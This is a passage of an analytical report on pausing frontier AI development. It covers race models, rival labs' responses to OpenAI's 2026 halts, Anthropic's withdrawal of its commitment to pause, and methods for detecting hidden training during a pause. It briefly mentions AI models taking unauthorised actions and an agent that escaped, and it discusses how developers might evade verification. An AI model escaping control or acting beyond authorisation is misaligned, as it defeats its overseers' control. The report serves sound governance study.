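How a country responds to a pause depends largely on how bad it is to come second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins safely receives a payoff of 1 and one that loses safely receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, a country has little reason to risk disaster to win, and a moratorium can serve both sides' interests. The model depends on governments judging *W* correctly, and a government that believes the winner takes everything will race even if that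 belief is wrong.

People may also race out of fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. The participants had far less at stake than a company would, but the result suggests that a leader's halt might calm a follower by easing its fear of falling behind.

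### Voluntary safety commitments in a race

Han and colleagues study promises by starting from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs more and is slower. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, the developers do better as a group by working safely when the risk of disaster is above about 33%. But unsafe work still spreads at any risk below about 78%, because careless developers are more successful and others copy them.

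*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can promise each other to work safely before they start. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If a developer breaks it, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down, but a developer that never promised can work unsafely without penalty.

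There is a range of conditions in which safety is collectively better but individual developers gain from carelessness. In the lower part of this range, the most successful developers offer to commit to safety, keep their word if the other side commits, and punish cheats. If there is no agreement, they work unsafely. When punishing a cheat harms the punisher a lot relative to the cheat, some developers begin to promise safety and then ignore it. Weaker institutional penalties also lead to less safety in this part of the range.

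This is much closer to a mutual agreement with penalties than to anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026. The model's closest strategy to a one-company halt is to work safely without making or demanding any promise, which prevails only when the risk is high. In this model, a company that thinks the risk is moderate would do better to offer a conditional pause than to stop regardless of what others do.

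Han and colleagues leave out several things that matter for frontier AI. Their main analysis has two developers at a time in a short race, and partners can tell when someone has cheated. Most importantly, in a disaster the careless developer loses its own winnings and nobody else is hurt. That is why speed can be worth a 30% risk of disaster in their model, a conclusion nobody should apply to a catastrophe that affects everyone.

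### What rivals did during OpenAI's halts

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks during the summer because its own models had taken unauthorised actions. The stoppage probably overlapped with OpenAI's halt or its aftermath, but given its cause, it is not evidence that one company's restraint spreads to another.

On August 19, Siegler wondered in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) whether the whole frontier was "sort of paused". He compared it to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, though he acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun releasing new models, which made the comparison look less apt.

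Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for nearly the opposite course. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reports that he published a 6,500-word essay in August calling for superintelligence to reach individuals as widely as possible instead of remaining with a few companies or governments. The essay is not evidence that Meta sped up its training because OpenAI had stopped, though the article's headline suggests as much.

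In September, several rivals became more open to slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though agreement might be difficult. On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals responded within nine hours. Musk, whose company is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

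These were endorsements of a slower pace, not halts. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant and would follow through. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show that their calls were a bid for favourable regulation or an election ploy.

OpenAI stopped again less than two weeks later, because an agent had escaped. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta do not appear to have announced matching halts during either of OpenAI's stops. There is also no good evidence that they sped up. Outsiders cannot see their training schedules, and halts of two weeks or less are too short to show up in release dates planned months ahead. OpenAI was still releasing frontier models in November, so neither halt visibly caused it to fall behind. That is mildly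 reassuring for a company considering a short stop, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of a six-month stop.

### China's answer and Amodei's condition

Benedict Collins reported in a TechRadar feature, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, that the Chinese government dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Berkowitz saw no comparable alarm about AI in China, and no leading Chinese laboratory seems to have publicly offered to slow down.

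But Beijing was replying to an essay that, besides proposing a slowdown, said a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. A government can reject that description of itself and still be willing to discuss mutual limits. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps are modest but suggest that some cooperation is possible. The Fudan University summary of a plan for laboratories in several countries to suspend work together shows that the idea is circulating in China, though the summary does not commit anyone.

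Amodei thinks China sets the limit on how far democracies can slow down. In his September essay, he wrote that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he supports a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and that he warns against American delays without one. Anthropic's own postponement is compatible with this position, because it was so narrow that it hardly reduced the American lead.

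Stronger measures would reach the limit sooner. On Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up two to five months of a lead, depending on the milestone. A lead of 6 to 12 months could cover that, but a three-month lead might not. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15% compute cap would use up even a 12-month lead.

Lifland agrees that the lead is shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires, but he would still pause first and negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then he would go as slowly as possible without losing.

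Parrack thinks the calculation starts from the wrong lead. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a gap that would take years to close. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times as many chips as its Chinese counterpart, it could match that lab's research speed with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for customers, security and safety work. If China put half its computing power into R&D and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over for deploying AI in the economy and the military.

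His argument is a good answer to the claim that America cannot delay at all. It is weaker as a defence of a complete stop, because chips do not preserve a research lead if a country is not allowed to use them for research. It supports slowing down to China's speed or a little above it, while watching closely for signs that China has caught up. China might also pool its chips while American companies compete. If four American companies shared the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would still be ahead of a single Chinese project, but with only just over twice its computing power.

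Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument about more ordinary safety rules. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. It adds that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for instance, asks for an enforceable treaty that China would sign.

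Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei does not fully support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. It is unclear which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. This is a fair objection to treating every lost month as a catastrophe. It has less force if AI can rapidly improve itself, since a short lead might then grow into a long one.

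### Chip controls

Export controls can help the leader stay ahead during a pause. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits how fast Chinese companies can train models and run experiments. If the controls work, American companies can slow down for longer before anyone overtakes them.

Anthropic has argued that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, that democracies already have a substantial lead in it, and that their main task is to keep that lead. Anthropic also benefits commercially if Chinese competitors have fewer chips, though that does not make the argument wrong. Amodei would seek coordination with China while "holding the line" on chip controls.

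Controls may achieve less than their supporters expect. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls for scrutiny of the assumption that controls will hold back China's own chip production and so widen the American lead. It notes that an ambitious American attempt to control the spread of AI came just before a Chinese engineering advance that made AI much easier to spread. Controls also cannot protect a lead from theft, because someone who steals a trained model does not need the chips to train it.

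The effect of chip export controls on cooperation is disputed. A government that cannot buy the best chips may see a pause as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and Beijing's talk of a Cold War playbook fits that suspicion. But a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a deal, and the United States can offer more restraint if it is less afraid of being overtaken. The hotline suggests that controls do not rule out limited cooperation, but reporting incidents is much easier to accept than halting research.

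Armstrong and colleagues' formula, *s* = *Δ* / *e*, shows why both sides may have a point. Chip controls can raise the leader's advantage, *Δ*, which allows more caution, but they may also raise enmity, *e*, which reduces it. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety level, *s*, stays at 50%. Nobody has measured either the lead or enmity for the United States and China, so the formula cannot settle the dispute. But it suggests that a government relying on chip controls to make a pause possible should try to keep relations from worsening as fast as its lead grows.

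## Whether companies keep voluntary promises to stop

Fear of being overtaken also affects what a company will promise. In 2023 Anthropic committed to stop training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to handle. It withdrew the commitment in February 2026, before any threshold had forced it to stop, and said publicly that it could not bind itself to rules its rivals might ignore.

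### How a conditional promise to stop works

A conditional commitment to pause is a company's promise, written into its own safety policy, to stop if its AI reaches a specified capability and the required safeguards are missing. The first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) took effect that September and used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

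Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack, or if it completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before deploying it, the company had to have leading experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

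Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The procedure was as follows:

1. Test the model whenever its effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, has grown fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. Set the tests to raise the alarm while the model is still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger.
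3. If the alarm sounds and the next level's safeguards are ready, activate them and continue.
4. If they are not ready, stop training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was real, stay stopped until the safeguards exist.
5. If the model has already passed the danger point, lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

A model that narrowly passed one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so the next test would come before the model reached the sixfold mark. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

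Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in responsible scaling policies, describes the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's own policy. But Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results, and its board could change the policy. The only stated exception to the commitment was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

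### How the promise narrowed

After a year, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its own rules. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it revised its policy, lengthening the interval between tests to six months and removing the fixed buffer because, it said, nobody could yet measure one reliably. These changes were sensible responses to practical problems, and the company had disclosed its lapses, but both changes relaxed requirements it had failed to meet.

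Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that the same revision greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many people still thought the commitment was binding.

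Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it trained models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that very few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. That may be right, but a company that can change a standard in the month it takes effect has a good deal of control over whether it complies.

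Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless adequate safeguards were in place.

### The decision of February 2026

Anthropic removed that wording on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved the most demanding future ones, such as security against theft by foreign states, to the list of recommendations. It wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

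Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

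Anthropic (2026) also admitted that the thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected that a model crossing one would alarm other companies and governments into acting too. In biology, however, its models began to pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models tend to arrive before such studies finish. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. In a report, the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

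Williams and Freund mention another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. The new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. There is no evidence that the incentive influenced Anthropic's judgement, and the company still published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage. But it was deciding a close case in which one answer would have been much worse for the company.

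Anthropic replaced the old promise with a duty to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The first situation will seldom arise when the leading companies are only a few months apart, and a single careless competitor rules out the second.

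This resembles the conditional promise that did well in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race. But developers in that model can see who has cheated. Anthropic has to judge its competitors' safety from outside, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to do so.

### Was the promise broken?

Many outsiders thought so. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some went on to dismiss AI companies' safety commitments altogether.

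Anthropic kept its word in a narrow sense. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the change with its reasons. It had also been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, so it never faced a case in which keeping the commitment to pause would have been very expensive. But a promise made in advance is meant to restrain a company when stopping becomes costly, and it does so poorly if the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches.

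Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception later, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They also value its new Risk Reports, which cover some models in internal use and explain why the company went ahead, though Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Deploying without the promised safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning. They doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect.

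Openly withdrawing the promise was probably better than leaving it in place with no intention of keeping it. But withdrawing a promise early harms a company far less than breaking it later, so a company that foresees trouble will nearly always withdraw. A notice period would help. If a weakened policy took effect only a year after its announcement, the old one would still apply to the models the company was about to build.

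Anthropic clarified in April that, despite the withdrawal, it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It has since halted some work voluntarily, most recently by delaying the training of its next model. But outsiders can no longer say in advance when it must stop. The policy in force since July keeps the appendix on competitors.

### The November statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of using its safety branding to win over investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

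One of the main charges against Anthropic is that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center's announcement criticised the company for this and for lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, report that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

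The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair to the February rewrite, which the company announced and defended at length. It fits the 2024 footnote better. The pledges did become weaker, and the signatories' complaint about branding does not depend on whether Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, because a company can keep the trust it gained from a promise even after it changes its mind.

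However, the reputational penalty was late and mild. It came nine months after the decision, and the next day the company still completed a record share offering.

### What rivals' policies allow

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contain clauses that, like Anthropic's, make the company's safeguards depend on what others do.

| Policy | What may release the company from its safeguards | Conditions |
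|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and, as far as possible, publish the case |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
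| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Failure of other developers to adopt similar protocols | None listed in the clause |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No release needed, because the duty to delay begins only with a clear lead or with proof that competitors are safe | The company's own judgement of its competitors |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest in the table, but the one about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. Suppose one reckless company has already created a 10% chance of disaster, and a second company's dangerous model would raise it to 10.5%. The second company can say it has added little risk. If every company reasons this way, each may end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

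The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also required the company to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level, until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI may have complied with this rule when it kept developing Astra after its "Critical" warning, if it had already specified those safeguards.

### How companies score on their commitments

In 2023, companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average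 was just above 50%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without reporting it. Companies also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about any other subject. Either way, outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. None of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a company would pause.

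The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accepted them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic's later refusal to commit unilaterally is hard to reconcile with this, although the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds.

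By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The study graded only the documents, so it doesn't show how carefully the companies behave. But the low scores do suggest that most companies had kept the easy part of the Seoul promise, which was to publish a framework, without saying precisely what would make them stop.

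### Responsible Care

Other industries have much longer records. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association set up Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. In its early years the programme had no outside audits, and the association did not expel members that neglected the codes.

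King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary programme, Responsible Care, worked. They used the US government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of business. They compared members of the programme with other chemical companies over time. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to join.

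A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. A likely explanation is that membership improved a company's image whether or not its plants became cleaner, and companies faced no penalty for neglecting the codes.

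Voluntary rules have worked better with modest checking. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. It sets no limit on pollution, but an outside auditor must certify each site and return periodically, and a site can lose its certificate. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than the rest, even after allowing for the facilities' earlier records and the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek certification.

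Outside audits are the most obvious difference between the two programmes. The facilities in the second study were also major sources of air pollution under federal law, so the voluntary standard added to legal limits that regulators already enforced with inspections and fines. Frontier AI companies' promises to pause have been subject to much less outside auditing and legal enforcement.

Without the toxic-release reports that the law required from chemical plants, researchers could not have discovered that Responsible Care was failing. No public register of large training runs exists, so outsiders would have no comparable data to show whether AI companies were neglecting their promises as chemical companies did.

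### When high compliance means little

A good record of keeping promises can also mislead. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that states tend to sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The fact that states obey most treaties without enforcement therefore doesn't show that enforcement matters little, as other scholars had concluded. Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires a state to depart from what it would otherwise do. Deeper agreements offer more to gain from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement.

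Suppose a company promises to pause training. Breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust, and each week without training costs it $200 million. The company will keep a promise to stop for up to five weeks and break a longer one. If it knows this, it will promise four weeks and keep to them, and observers will record perfect compliance. That record doesn't show how the company would treat a six-month promise, which would cost about $5.2 billion to keep. To make the longer promise credible, somebody would have to raise the penalty for breaking it above $5.2 billion.

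Several AI commitments look shallow in this sense. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic noted that it had already committed to many of its safeguards for current models, and that they overlapped substantially with its promises to the White House. Keeping such promises is worthwhile because it stops a company from weakening its existing safeguards, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would keep a promise to halt a profitable model.

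Penalties do not automatically solve the problem when companies write their own rules. California's 2025 law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework. This gives companies some reason to follow their frameworks, but also some reason to promise less in them. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so courts may not be able to enforce the promises the public knows best.

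It therefore helps to compare a promise to stop with what the company would have done without it. By that standard, Anthropic's original commitment required a bigger change than most of the promises companies have kept. Anthropic withdrew the commitment because it expected that keeping it would eventually mean stopping while others continued.

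## Whether secret work continues and can be detected

Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to stop, so outsiders knew at once that the promise no longer applied. A developer could instead secretly break its promise without withdrawing it. The public and lawmakers would then believe it was showing restraint when it wasn't, which is the most direct way for a pause to create false reassurance.

Nobody has documented a concealed breach of an AI pause. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the 2026 halts were short and neither company named an outsider to check them.

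### Three kinds of hidden work

A company can secretly continue AI development from the first day of a halt, using its existing buildings, chips and staff. From outside, a data centre used to train a model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

A government can hide a separate project, but it has to obtain thousands of chips, house and power them, recruit researchers, and keep all of this from foreign intelligence services. That would probably take many months, so a secret state project seriously threatens a long international agreement but hardly matters during a six-week halt.

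A developer can also relabel its work as something the pause permits. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and a company can learn a lot about training a large model by training a small one. Some labels will be dishonest, but people will also sincerely disagree about which work the pause permits. Larsen and Dean's proposal for compute caps partly addresses this problem by counting any work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work.

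During a short voluntary halt, a company can easily continue work in-house or relabel it as work the halt doesn't cover, especially if the terms are narrow. If a company says it has stopped all training, a single training job disproves the claim. OpenAI's first halt covered only some models, so an outsider would have had to know which model each job was for to check it. Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. On July 15, Anthropic's most capable model was used only internally.

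### What outsiders can observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers used their declared computing as claimed, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

Chips are the best place to start when trying to detect secret work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to spot secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips at the factory, track their sale, and install cameras to check that they stay where their owners say they are. Some chips could still be smuggled, and inspectors would also have to find those sold before the counting began. Tracking a chip's location also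 wouldn't show what it is being used for.

Power use and satellite images help to find large sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips of the kind that were standard in 2023 needs roughly 140 megawatts, along with cooling equipment and a substation that are hard to conceal. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. An image of a known data centre doesn't show whether its owner is respecting a halt. Power readings from inside the building could reveal more, since the chips' power use varies with the kind of work they are doing, but Scher and Thiergart expect the kinds of work to be difficult to tell apart if a government is trying to deceive inspectors.

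Financial records can show who bought chips, rented computing power or paid for electricity. They are better at revealing a new project than at confirming a pause, because a company pays for its data centres regardless of what it runs on them. A listed company's quarterly accounts are also not nearly detailed enough to show whether one stage of training stopped for six weeks.

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into networks. They don't need permission from the country they are watching, which makes them the main safeguard against a secret state project. However, an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its source, and the accused government can dismiss a claim that nobody else can examine.

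### What an inspection can establish

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and compare the company's records of its work with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting:

1. The company keeps a register of everything its chips do.
2. Inspectors check part of the register, for instance by running some of the declared jobs again in a data centre that both sides trust.
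3. They add up the chip-hours they have verified and subtract them from the total available.
4. If too few hours remain for a prohibited training run, the site cannot have carried one out.

Suppose a site with 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can verify all but 300,000 of them. Those unverified hours would be enough for a prohibited training run that needed 200,000 chip-hours, but not for one that needed two million. Ten such sites would have three million unverified hours, so together they might have done the larger run. This is why Scher and Thiergart worry about distributed training, which spreads the training of one model across many data centres. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

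Inspectors could also restrict what chips can do by letting a group of, say, 128 communicate freely with each other while limiting the group's connection to everything else. This would hinder training across many chips, which requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, but a model could still answer questions because it sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code.

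Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could catch a violation. Three are technical and use security features built into chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The human layers could be ready soonest, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

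Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, though most of the other methods they examine need years of research and development first. A company that wanted outsiders to confirm a halt could therefore let them in to read its logs without waiting for new chips.

The research also applies better to large training runs than to the pauses companies have tried. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover other stages. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers detecting unauthorised development and leaves the unauthorised use of finished models to future work. An inspector could therefore confirm that no enormous pretraining run took place and still miss forbidden reinforcement learning or a breach of a waiting period.

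### How large a hidden project could be

Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A project near the bottom of that range might run 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip in 2023, for six months. A rough calculation, assuming the chips work at 40% of their top speed, gives about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is around what outside analysts estimate was used to train GPT-4, and three times the threshold in the Californian bill. The site would need about seven megawatts, as much as several thousand American homes. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, and better software can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

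A GPT-4-sized run would not produce a frontier model today, so a project trying to overtake everyone else would need far more chips or a stolen model to start from. If a country owned two million AI chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, 40,000 would be missing. Under the square-root rule, a research project with 2% of the original computing power works at about 14% of the original speed. It would make about six days of normal progress in six weeks, but nearly a year and a half of normal progress in ten years.

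The rule may overestimate how fast the hidden project would advance, since the AI Futures Project's simulations found that large cuts in computing power slow research by more than the rule predicts. But the project would speed up if its models became good enough to do much of the research. In either case, a small secret project becomes dangerous mainly when the public pause is long. During a short pause, a company that quietly keeps using all its existing chips gains far more than a small secret project does.

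### Why a short halt can end before anyone finds cheating

Detection takes time. If the chance of discovering a hidden violation is *p* each month, and each month is independent of the others, the chance of discovering it within *n* months is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a violation has a 5% chance of being detected each month, the chance of detecting it within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, so it is slightly more likely than not to go undetected all year. The table compares this with six independent methods, one for each of Baker and colleagues' six layers. Each method also has a 5% chance a month, an invented figure that treats the layers as equally strong.

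| Length of the violation | One method | Six independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 13% |
| Six weeks | 7% | 35% |
| Six months | 26% | 84% |
| One year | 46% | 98% |
| Two years | 71% | Over 99% |

Even with six detection methods, a company that cheated throughout a six-week halt would more likely than not go undetected. A single method would need about a 40% chance of detecting the cheating each month to have an even chance of catching it within the six weeks.

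Late discovery can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. The expected penalty has to exceed what the company gains by cheating, so a 7% chance of detection requires a penalty more than 14 times the gain, and a 46% chance requires just over twice the gain. Breaking a voluntary halt carries no penalty besides lost trust, and the breach may attract little attention if it comes to light a year after everyone resumed training.

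The calculation also shows that finding no cheating during a pause is weak evidence that none is happening. An observer who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is cheating should lower that to about 19% after six weeks without a discovery and to 12% after a year.

Assuming that each month is independent overstates the inspectors' chances. If nobody has access to the place where the work is happening, looking elsewhere for twelve months is no more useful than looking for one. Suppose that half of all hidden projects are beyond the reach of a method, and that it has a 10% chance a month of finding any of the others. On average, it still finds 5% of projects in the first month, but it finds only 36% over a year and will never find more than half. In that case, adding a different kind of check helps much more than running the same one for longer.

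An inspector who notices an unexplained training job needs time to find out what it was. The company will usually have an innocent explanation, which may be true. If the investigation takes three months, a six-week halt will end before anyone can say whether work really stopped. Inspectors therefore need to be in place, with agreed access, before a short halt begins.

### What embedded evaluators can confirm

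Embedded evaluators could provide that access. Amodei calls them the key step in making commitments to pace AI development verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace and lets them use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

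The strongest case for embedding evaluators is that much of the danger arises before a company has a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. The same reasoning applies to a pause, because an evaluator can't tell from a finished model whether the company trained it during a promised pause.

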